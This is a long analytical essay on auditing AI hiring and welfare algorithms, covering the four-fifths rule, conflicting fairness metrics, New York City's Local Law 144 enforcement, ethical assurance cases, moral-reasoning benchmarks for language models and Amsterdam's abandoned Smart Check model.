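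The 0.8 that many people treat as the pass mark comes from the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The rule is a rough guide for deciding which practices to examine more closely. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to show that its test is necessary for the job, and under the guidelines a ratio of 0.85 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

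Burrows chaired the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows argues that under civil rights law, the question for every screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio can't show this. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless for identifying applicants who can do the job.

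### Three results from the same 200 applicants

To see what the impact ratio leaves out, suppose the hiring tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in A and 20 in B are qualified. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
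| Qualified applicants passed | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 10 | 16 |
| Total passed | 50 | 32 |
| Share of qualified applicants passed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants passed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

Three assessors could each correctly report a different result for the same tool. The first would find that the impact ratio for group B is 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64, well below four-fifths. The second, comparing error rates, would find no difference between the groups. The third, looking only at the applicants the tool passed, would find that a pass is a much better sign of being qualified in group A than in group B.

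The impact ratio is also less precise when there are fewer applicants. If these 200 people are a random sample of everyone the tool screens, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.45 to 0.91, so the long-run ratio could be above four-fifths. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.71. New York's rules do not require the auditor to report this interval, and the city has not defined what makes an audit statistically significant.

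### Why the figures conflict

The vendor might hope to make all of these figures equal by improving the tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used an identity to show why this is usually impossible:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passes.
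- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool passes.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of passed applicants who are qualified.

The identity follows from counting the people the tool passes. A group of *N* applicants has *pN* qualified members, and the tool passes TPR × *pN* of them. It also passes FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of the unqualified. By the definition of PPV, the tool passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants for every qualified one, so:

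FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × *pN*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives the identity. In group A, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B, it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

If the vendor gives both groups the same TPR and the same PPV, the last two factors in the identity are the same for A and B, so each group's false positive rate must be proportional to its *p*/(1 − *p*). That ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rate in B has to be a quarter of the rate in A. If the vendor leaves group A alone, the tool must still pass 16 qualified applicants in B but only four unqualified ones instead of 16. Applicants who pass would then be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. However, an unqualified applicant in A would be four times as likely to pass as one in B, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.40.

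The vendor could instead equalise the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, and let the true positive rate vary. With a false positive rate of 5% and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups, the tool would pass 80% of qualified applicants in B and only 20% in A.

Equal selection rates can require the tool to pass more unqualified applicants. If it passes 50 people from each group, at least 30 of the 50 from B must be unqualified, because B has only 20 qualified applicants. Even reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 means passing eight more people from B, and at least four of them would be unqualified, because the tool has rejected only four qualified applicants in that group. The vendor also can't lower the cut-off score for group B alone, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex.

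The main exceptions to this conflict are when the groups have the same base rate and when the tool makes no errors. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. Except in those two cases, such a tool can't meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same probability in both groups, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

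The conflict can also be small enough to ignore. If 45 of the applicants in B were qualified instead of 20, and the error rates stayed the same, 77% of the applicants passed in B would be qualified, compared with 80% in A, and the impact ratio would be 0.94. An employer could reasonably accept differences of that size. An assessor should therefore calculate how large the conflict is before telling an employer that it faces a hard choice.

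### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new charge in the following two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. Among defendants COMPAS labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

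ProPublica compared false positive rates, and Northpointe compared predictive values. Both sets of figures were right, but because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants, the identity meant that an imperfect tool could hardly have satisfied both sides. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that ProPublica's audit revealed systemic racial bias. That is fair if bias means unequal false positive rates, but Northpointe disputed that definition.

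### Who decides which figure matters

An assessor can report every number in the table for groups A and B, with a margin of error, and another assessor with the same data should get the same results. The data do not determine which row ought to be equal across the two groups, and there are serious arguments for each.

Equal true positive rates matter to qualified applicants, who then have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. Equal predictive values matter to recruiters, who want a pass to be equally likely to indicate a qualified applicant in either group. If it isn't, recruiters may learn to discount passes from group B, which would hurt the 16 qualified people who passed in that group. Equal selection rates appeal to people who distrust the record of who is qualified, or who think an employer should not perpetuate disadvantages that began at school. New York's council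 chose selection rates as the measure auditors must calculate for the published audit, but that doesn't refute the arguments for the other measures.

Someone also has to decide which groups a bias test compares. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a bias audit would leave out two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met while building software for these audits at Eticas, an AI audit firm. But adding groups makes each one smaller. The city's first example already has 14 combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. Splitting each by age at 40 would make 28, many with too few people for a useful ratio. An assessor who calculates 28 ratios should also expect some to be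 low by chance.

### Whether "qualified" is recorded fairly

The calculations for groups A and B assumed that 20 applicants in B were qualified. In practice, that number comes from records such as recruiters' past decisions or managers' ratings of the people they hired. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

If recruiters used to undervalue people in group B, the record might show 20 qualified applicants in that group when there were 35. The tool passes 16 of the 20 recorded as qualified. If it treats the other 15 like everyone else recorded as unqualified, it passes three of them. In total, it passes 19 of the 35 qualified applicants in B, or 54%, compared with 80% in A. An assessor who relied on the record would find a pass rate of 80% in both groups and report that the tool treated qualified people equally.

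A larger sample wouldn't reveal this error. The assessor could ask experts to rate a random selection of applications again, with names and other signs of group membership removed, and compare their ratings with the record. Blind ratings would help show whether recruiters had marked down equally good applications from some groups. They wouldn't settle whether the definition of "qualified" should include, say, five years of unbroken employment.

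The impact ratio avoids the problem because the auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified, which is an advantage where the record is poor. For the same reason, the ratio can't distinguish a tool that overlooks qualified applicants in group B from one that correctly finds fewer qualified applicants in that group.

### Missing demographic data

All of these measures require the assessor to know each applicant's group, but many applicants decline to say. In the city's first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex, race or ethnicity was unknown, about 9% of the total. The auditor must report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the ratios.

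How much the 250 unknown applicants could change a ratio depends on the size of the group. In the worst case for women, the impact ratio by sex would fall from 0.98 to about 0.81. The ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to about 0.51 if all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected. Nobody would expect such an extreme case, but an auditor can calculate these limits from the figures the employer has to publish, plus the number of unknown applicants selected. Readers could see from the limits that the second decimal place deserves little weight.

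New York City does not let auditors fill gaps in the data by inferring people's sex or race, for example with software that guesses from names. Such guesses can be wrong more often for some groups than for others, which would distort the ratios. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use other employers' data or test data, which can include invented applicants. The city requires only an explanation of where test data came from. A vendor could therefore supply neat, complete applications that the tool handles well, even if many real applicants have gaps in their careers or unusual job titles.

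### Choosing data that pass

Several employers that use the same tool may rely on one audit of their combined data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, as long as each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Combining data gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a poor result. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one employer, the impact ratio for that employer is 0.60. If it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women for the other employers in the audit, the combined ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can publish that figure.

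According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also does not stop an auditor from excluding particular periods of historical data, although the published summary must disclose the choice. The paper adds that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to interpret the evidence. A vendor whose tool did badly in the spring could ask for an audit that begins in June, after an update. This might be reasonable, since employers want to know about the current version, but a vendor with something to hide could make the same request.

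Vendors can also pick the measure when no law prescribes one. The vendor in the example with groups A and B could truthfully advertise equal error rates, while a competitor whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.95 could advertise that and leave out its error rates. Customers would learn very little from comparing the two claims. An assessor should therefore fix the measures, groups, dates and data sources in advance and report every result. The employer should ask for its own figures alongside the combined ones.

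### How the law has worked

In *Null Compliance* (2024), the earliest large study of compliance, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Those numbers don't show that more than 370 employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If recruiters give the hiring tool's score the same weight as work experience, the employer can decide it needs no audit. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, or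 is ignoring the law. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

The high ratios are hard to interpret for the same reason. The audited tools may have selected people at similar rates across groups. Or employers with poor results may have changed their tools, stopped using them, or concluded that the law didn't apply.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's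 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a working hotline would probably bring in few complaints, because rejected applicants may not know that the employer used a hiring tool and can't see how it treated other people.

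Both reviews started with companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had found to have published audits. The count of 17 potential problems therefore leaves out employers that should have published an audit but didn't.

Six months before the Comptroller's report, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) adds that the previous city administration had provided no new resources to make up for this. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

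Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had done little to look for any. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which offers to help employers with these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

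### Changes in 2026

Enforcement may become stricter under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Fines are still small for a large employer, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the bias audit.

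Other states have not copied the audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, without requiring them to commission an audit. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices to applicants but not bias testing. Courts may still consider evidence of such testing when an employer faces a discrimination claim. Employers in both states therefore have a reason to test their tools, but they don't have to publish the results.

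The federal government is moving away from the four-fifths rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines' approach to unequal effects conflicts with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November that would rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines from January 2027, National Law Review reported. Burrows regards the administration's campaign as an attack on a basic civil rights protection. New York's auditors could still calculate impact ratios without the federal guidelines, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules, but readers of the audits would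 lose the official source of the 0.8 benchmark.

Another federal decision affects Local Law 144 more directly. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The law defines the groups to be audited as the categories that employers must report to the EEOC under that requirement. Once the requirement ends, an employer could argue that no categories are left to audit, and it is unclear whether a court would agree. The city council could remove the doubt by writing the categories into the law, and it could also add age and disability.

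## Whether an assessor can judge outputs to be ethical

Even after a bias audit finds that a hiring tool selects women at 0.98 times the rate of men, people can still disagree about whether the tool treats applicants rightly. Suppose a well-qualified bookkeeper spent three years caring for a dying parent, and the tool ranks her below applicants with unbroken careers. The employer's records show that people with such gaps tend to leave a little sooner, so the ranking may be accurate by the employer's own measure. The bookkeeper thinks it is wrong to hold those years against her. An assessor might agree, but it is hard to see how they could turn that opinion into a conclusion other people can rely on.

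### The sceptical argument

The argument that nobody can do this has three premises:

1. An assurance engagement needs suitable criteria.
2. "Ethical" has no criteria that competent assessors can apply with reasonably consistent results.
3. If the parties replace "ethical" with a norm they can measure, the question changes from "is it right?" to "does it meet this norm?"

If all three are true, nobody can give assurance that an output is morally right.

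Assessors could disagree about the bookkeeper, as they could about whether the tool is fair, for example because they differ over whether employers should bear some of the cost of caring for the sick. To get agreement, the vendor could promise that applicants with career gaps due to caring will pass at a rate at least 90% of that for other applicants with the same experience. Assessors could test that, but someone who thinks any penalty for such gaps is wrong could still object.

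The argument holds even if moral truths exist. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that moral thinking lacks the "ground truth" available in other tasks, and cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that values are not part of the fabric of the world. But even if Mackie is wrong and there is a right answer about the bookkeeper, an assessor needs a way of reaching it that other competent assessors could repeat. The assessor can still hold and publish a moral opinion, as a newspaper columnist might.

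### Ethical arguments instead of pass marks

Engineers often give assurance through an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step, rather than through a single pass mark. Regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare use such cases when deciding whether to approve a system. If an argument can justify confidence that an aircraft is acceptably safe, perhaps one can also justify confidence that a hiring tool is ethically acceptable.

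*Ethical assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2022) sets out how to build such a case. The developer starts with an ethical goal, which must name the system, the setting and the value at stake. The developer then makes claims about the system and the project, gives evidence for each, and adds a *warrant* explaining why the evidence supports the claim. In the paper's example, a hospital uses software to decide which patients need attention first. Test results show that the software satisfies a mathematical fairness constraint, and the warrant is that a representative group of patients and experts chose that constraint after discussing the alternatives.

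For the hiring tool, the claim might be that it treats career gaps taken to care for someone fairly because it ignores any gap of less than five years. The evidence would be a test in which otherwise identical applications, with and without such a gap, got the same score. The warrant might be that carers' groups and employers had agreed that a gap of that length is weak evidence about ability. Someone who disagrees can see which step to dispute, which would be harder if they were told only that the tool is fair.

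Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, go further and define the use of a system as ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. The team making the case for the system lists what each affected group gains, what risks the group still bears, and how the system limits the group's control over its own affairs. The team then looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, a group that bears risk for a very small benefit must get compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the whole distribution of benefits, risks and constraints, and adjust it until nobody has to make an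 unpalatable compromise to accept it.

This method can produce definite findings. The employer saves time by using the hiring tool and the vendor earns money, but applicants with unusual careers face a higher risk of wrongful rejection and may gain nothing. Two assessors who followed the pattern would probably both object to that. The employer might respond by having a recruiter read every such application and giving those applicants a faster answer. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that an employer who cannot fix the problem should not deploy the tool.

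Agreement becomes less likely at the last steps. Porter and colleagues leave open what counts as an "undue" constraint on autonomy. They also distinguish reasonable rejection from actual rejection, since anyone can object to anything, so somebody has to decide whether the bookkeeper's complaint is reasonable, which is the moral question the assessor started with. They describe their pattern as a support for human judgment, and recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep powerful participants from dominating the discussion.

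An assessor can use records to check much of an ethical assurance case, including whether carers' groups took part, whether the test results match what the developer reports, and whether the developer answered each objection. But the assessor has to make a moral judgment to decide whether the case's argument succeeds, and another assessor may judge differently.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, made a similar distinction in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021). "Compliance assurance" compares a system with an existing standard and needs an independent third party. "Risk assurance" addresses an open-ended question, depends on the judgment of whoever carries it out, and does not strictly require independence. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), also from the CDEI, gives the example of whether an individual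 AI decision is fair in its context. Ethical assurance cases therefore show that people can earn confidence in a moral claim without a pass mark. But "assurance" then has a wider meaning than in ISAE 3000, and the reader has to rely on the argument, because the assessor's signature adds little to its moral part.

The comparison with safety also has a limit. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, and an independent review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise. Burr and Leslie blame the organisation's culture more than the method, but acknowledge that the evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer is inconclusive. A company could write an equally hollow ethical case for a hiring tool, and nothing as conspicuous as a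 crash would expose it, because an applicant who was unfairly rejected would simply not hear back.

### How far moral experts agree

The premise that competent assessors cannot apply ethical criteria consistently is partly factual, and researchers have collected some evidence on it. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, such as whether a response identifies a particular consideration or explains a trade-off, each weighted from −3 to +3. For the bookkeeper's case, a rubric might give 2 points for considering who usually does unpaid care and deduct 3 for recommending something illegal.

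To check the scoring, two experts independently graded three models' responses to 100 of the dilemmas. Their agreement on whether a response met a criterion had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, and it shows that at least some assessments involving ethics are more than a matter of taste.

But the experts agreed about whether a response contained particular content. One expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it, so the figure does not show whether two experts working separately would have chosen the same criteria or weights. An assessor also needs agreement on those choices, because someone has to choose the criteria before anyone can apply them.

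The rubrics also do not determine which conclusion is right, and their designers did not want them to. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one answer and another group wrote them for the opposite answer. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that good arguments on either side score about equally well. An assessor could therefore give equally high marks to an argument for ranking the bookkeeper lower and an argument against it. Those marks would help in judging how well a model reasons about such cases, but the employer could not use them to decide what to do about her.

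*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that MoReBench scores depend heavily on how the experts worded their criteria. Strong models had originally scored roughly 60% to 75%, which seemed mediocre. Zhu and Lazar checked 11,450 of the criteria against MoReBench's instruction that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. They rewrote the 44% that failed, many of which demanded a particular line of argument or combined several requirements. This raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 on the same responses.

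The higher figure warrants caution. Two of the models that took the test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also proposed and reviewed the rewrites. More general criteria are easier for anyone to satisfy, and nobody gave human experts the same test for comparison. After the rewrite, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, almost as high as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Criteria general enough for most experts to accept may therefore be too general to distinguish good moral reasoning from very good moral reasoning.

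Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own rubrics. They compared these with the experts' rubrics on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the models seemed to have missed the most expert points on them. The rubrics from 11 models lacked 2,542 points found in the experts' versions but added 5,748 that the experts had left out. Some of the additions concern how to present an argument, which philosophers may not count as a moral consideration. Others concern deception, dignity or shame. Suitable criteria must be complete as well as reliable, and by this comparison the experts' rubrics were incomplete.

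The sceptic's premise is still too strong, because some moral questions are easy. If a tool marked applicants down for being Black, competent assessors would agree without a rubric that this was wrong. As a sceptic can point out, the law often prohibits the easy cases already, so an assessor can cite it instead, but laws have gaps and differ between countries. The more serious difficulty is that, although an assessor could report a plain wrong with some confidence, finding none would not show that the tool's treatment of the bookkeeper was right.

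### Testing the system's moral competence

An assessor might try to establish that the system makes moral judgments well instead of judging each output, as an employer relies on a doctor's qualifications without reviewing every diagnosis. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for testing this in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's magazine, interviewed one of them, the philosopher Joshua May. The researchers distinguish *moral performance*, producing acceptable outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

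A model can perform well on moral dilemmas without moral competence because its training data contain many dilemmas and commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", meaning that the model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Testers therefore need dilemmas that the model has not seen. They also need to ask the same question in different forms, since researchers have found models that gave opposite answers when the format changed from multiple choice to a short written response.

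Another part of the plan is to vary one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it conceals a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day. For the hiring tool, a tester could submit the bookkeeper's application on a Monday and a Tuesday, or in two typefaces, and check that her rank stays the same. Assessors would easily agree on that result. The tester could also change the reason for the gap from caring to travelling or to a prison sentence. Whether her rank ought to change then depends on what employers may hold against people, and assessors would again disagree about that.

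The DeepMind group acknowledges that moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life, which it calls pluralism, and does not think a clever test can remove the variation. It suggests that a global initiative may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. An international employer would then have to decide which evaluation to use when someone in Lagos applies for a job in Oslo.

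Existing tests do not yet follow this plan. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or crowd workers, and only ten assessed whether an answer was reasonable. The survey argues that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing.

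Nearly all the surveyed tests also give the model a dilemma with the moral features already picked out. By the survey's count, only one paper made a model find them in raw information. A hiring tool has to find them itself. The bookkeeper's CV contains two dates three years apart, and nothing in it indicates that the gap raises a moral question. A tool might discuss career gaps thoughtfully when asked about them and still mark her down without taking into account why she stopped work.

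Better tests would give an employer a reason to expect better judgments, just as a qualification does. They would not show that any particular judgment was right, since competent people make mistakes and disagree. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Auditing against ethical principles

Many auditors accept that asking whether a system meets a measurable norm is different from asking whether its outputs are ethical, but think the first question is still worth answering. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi developed what they call *ethics-based auditing*. In their definition, quoted by Verma and colleagues, the auditor assesses behaviour "for consistency with predefined standards, regulations, or norms". If an employer has promised that a person will read every application before rejecting it, the auditor checks whether people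 do, without having to decide whether the promise is the right one.

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, say that audits alone cannot guarantee that a system is "ethical" in a universal sense. They think the greatest benefit may be that audits make hidden choices visible. For example, collecting more personal data may reduce racial bias in a face recognition system but leave people with less privacy. An audit can show that the developer made this trade-off and who approved it. Similarly, a report on the hiring tool could show that the vendor had settled on 90% for applicants with caring gaps without consulting any carers. Readers could then debate a decision they would otherwise not have known about.

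In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and operations, published a framework for auditing government algorithms. The framework drew on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It connected each principle to matters that auditors could investigate. For example, auditors ask whether the agency has checked its model for bias (fairness) and whether staff can review the algorithm's decisions (autonomy).

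In 2022 the court applied the framework to nine algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. One of the six was a police system for predicting where crimes would occur, which the police had not checked for bias. This was a serious omission under any theory of justice, and parliament could raise this specific failure with ministers. But the police could satisfy the norm by running a check, and the audit would still not settle whether they ought to send more officers to a neighbourhood because an algorithm predicted crime there.

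Auditors risk gradually losing sight of such questions. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit will produce records that auditors can use, and it may come to treat those records as the whole of its ethical duty. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, requires every rule to be measurable and to have a yes-or-no answer. Its auditors could check whether an employer had recorded a reason for counting career gaps, but they could assess whether the reason was good enough only if someone first turned that question into another yes-or-no rule.

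All measurement uses stand-ins, as a defender of ethical norms could point out. An assessor who counts invented qualifications, for example, is using that count as a stand-in for the accuracy of the summaries. But people who compare a summary with an application mostly agree about which qualifications are invented, so they can notice when a measure misses some. People who disagree about the bookkeeper have no such shared reference for correcting the norm.

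The loss is therefore greater for some norms than for others. Most people think employers should not deceive applicants about whether a program ranks them. A rule requiring employers to tell applicants captures most of that moral concern, so an assessor who finds that an employer follows the rule has established something close to what people wanted to know. A rule about caring gaps captures much less, because people want different things from it.

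### Models tested against their developers' rules

AI developers now publish norms for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave, including when values conflict. An outsider can use them as criteria and test whether the models comply.

How well an assessor can test a model against a written norm depends on the clause. Anthropic's 2026 constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone create biological weapons. An assessor can try to make the model break that rule, and most people would recognise a violation. But most of the document relies on values and judgment instead of fixed rules. To test whether the model showed good judgment, the assessor has to decide what good judgment required, which is the same moral question the norm was supposed to replace.

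In 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as a user's freedom and the prevention of harm, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed sharply on more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models violated OpenAI's Model Spec five to thirteen times as often on those requests. When three AI judges applied the Model Spec to the same responses, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). Some of the disagreement may be due to the judges' own weaknesses, but the team also found passages in the Model Spec that supported conflicting readings.

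Stanford researchers ran a more modest test of whether models follow their developer's published guidelines, with the developer's own model as the judge. A company's models should meet at least this standard. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the guidelines and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This result is useful even to someone who disagrees with the guidelines, because a company that can't get its model to follow its own rules may also struggle to make it follow rules set by others.

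A high score would be harder to interpret, since the developer wrote the rules. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning many moral views into a principle, label or score that a company can use to train and test a model. According to the study, Anthropic often makes its own moral judgments earlier, when it chooses the principles, labels and thresholds. A tester who reports 99% compliance has therefore confirmed that the model behaves as Anthropic thinks it should.

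A developer can also improve its score by changing the document. For example, the bookkeeper's ranking would violate a rule to "never penalise a caring gap", but it might comply if the hiring vendor changed the rule to "consider career gaps in context". An assessor should therefore report which version of the norm applied and what changed from the last one. Letting people outside the company propose changes and get a public answer would help more. The norm would then be more legitimate, though people who lost the argument could still think it wrong.

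### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested nearly all of these methods when it tried to build a fair algorithm for welfare applications. Dutch officials had reason to be careful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm was central to a childcare benefits scandal in which the state falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Rotterdam had used an algorithm to rank welfare recipients for investigation, and the city told reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

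Amsterdam's Smart Check model gave each welfare application a risk score, using information such as the applicant's income, assets, addresses and earlier claims. It labelled high-scoring applications as worth investigating, and a member of staff would then look into them. The city wanted a model that was less biased and more effective than its existing procedure, and that could show staff which data had led to a label, according to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam.

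The documented preparation was thorough. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The city also consulted experts, excluded nationality and gender as inputs, and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data.

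The city then tested the revised model on real applications from April to August 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting. The model was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. The investigation that made the story widely known appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

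This was a successful test of performance. The city had said what it wanted the model to achieve, measured the results in real use and stopped when they were poor. An assessor could have confirmed each step. As in hiring, the bias figures were only as reliable as the records they were based on, because past investigations reflected what caseworkers had chosen to look for.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on its policies for people on welfare, and some of its members were on welfare themselves. The council worried that Smart Check might be biased, but it also had an objection that a fairer model would not have met. It opposed using an algorithm to look for suspects among people who were asking for help, and thought the city should put its effort into helping them.

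Bias tests could not have detected the problem the council saw, because they compare one group of applicants with another. Suppose 1,000 honest men and 1,000 honest women apply. If the model wrongly flags 50 of each, the test shows no difference. If it wrongly flags 200 of each, four times as many honest people face an investigation, and the test still shows no difference. A limit on the total number of wrongful investigations would catch that increase, but setting one means accepting some wrongful investigations in return for catching fraud, which is what the council disputed.

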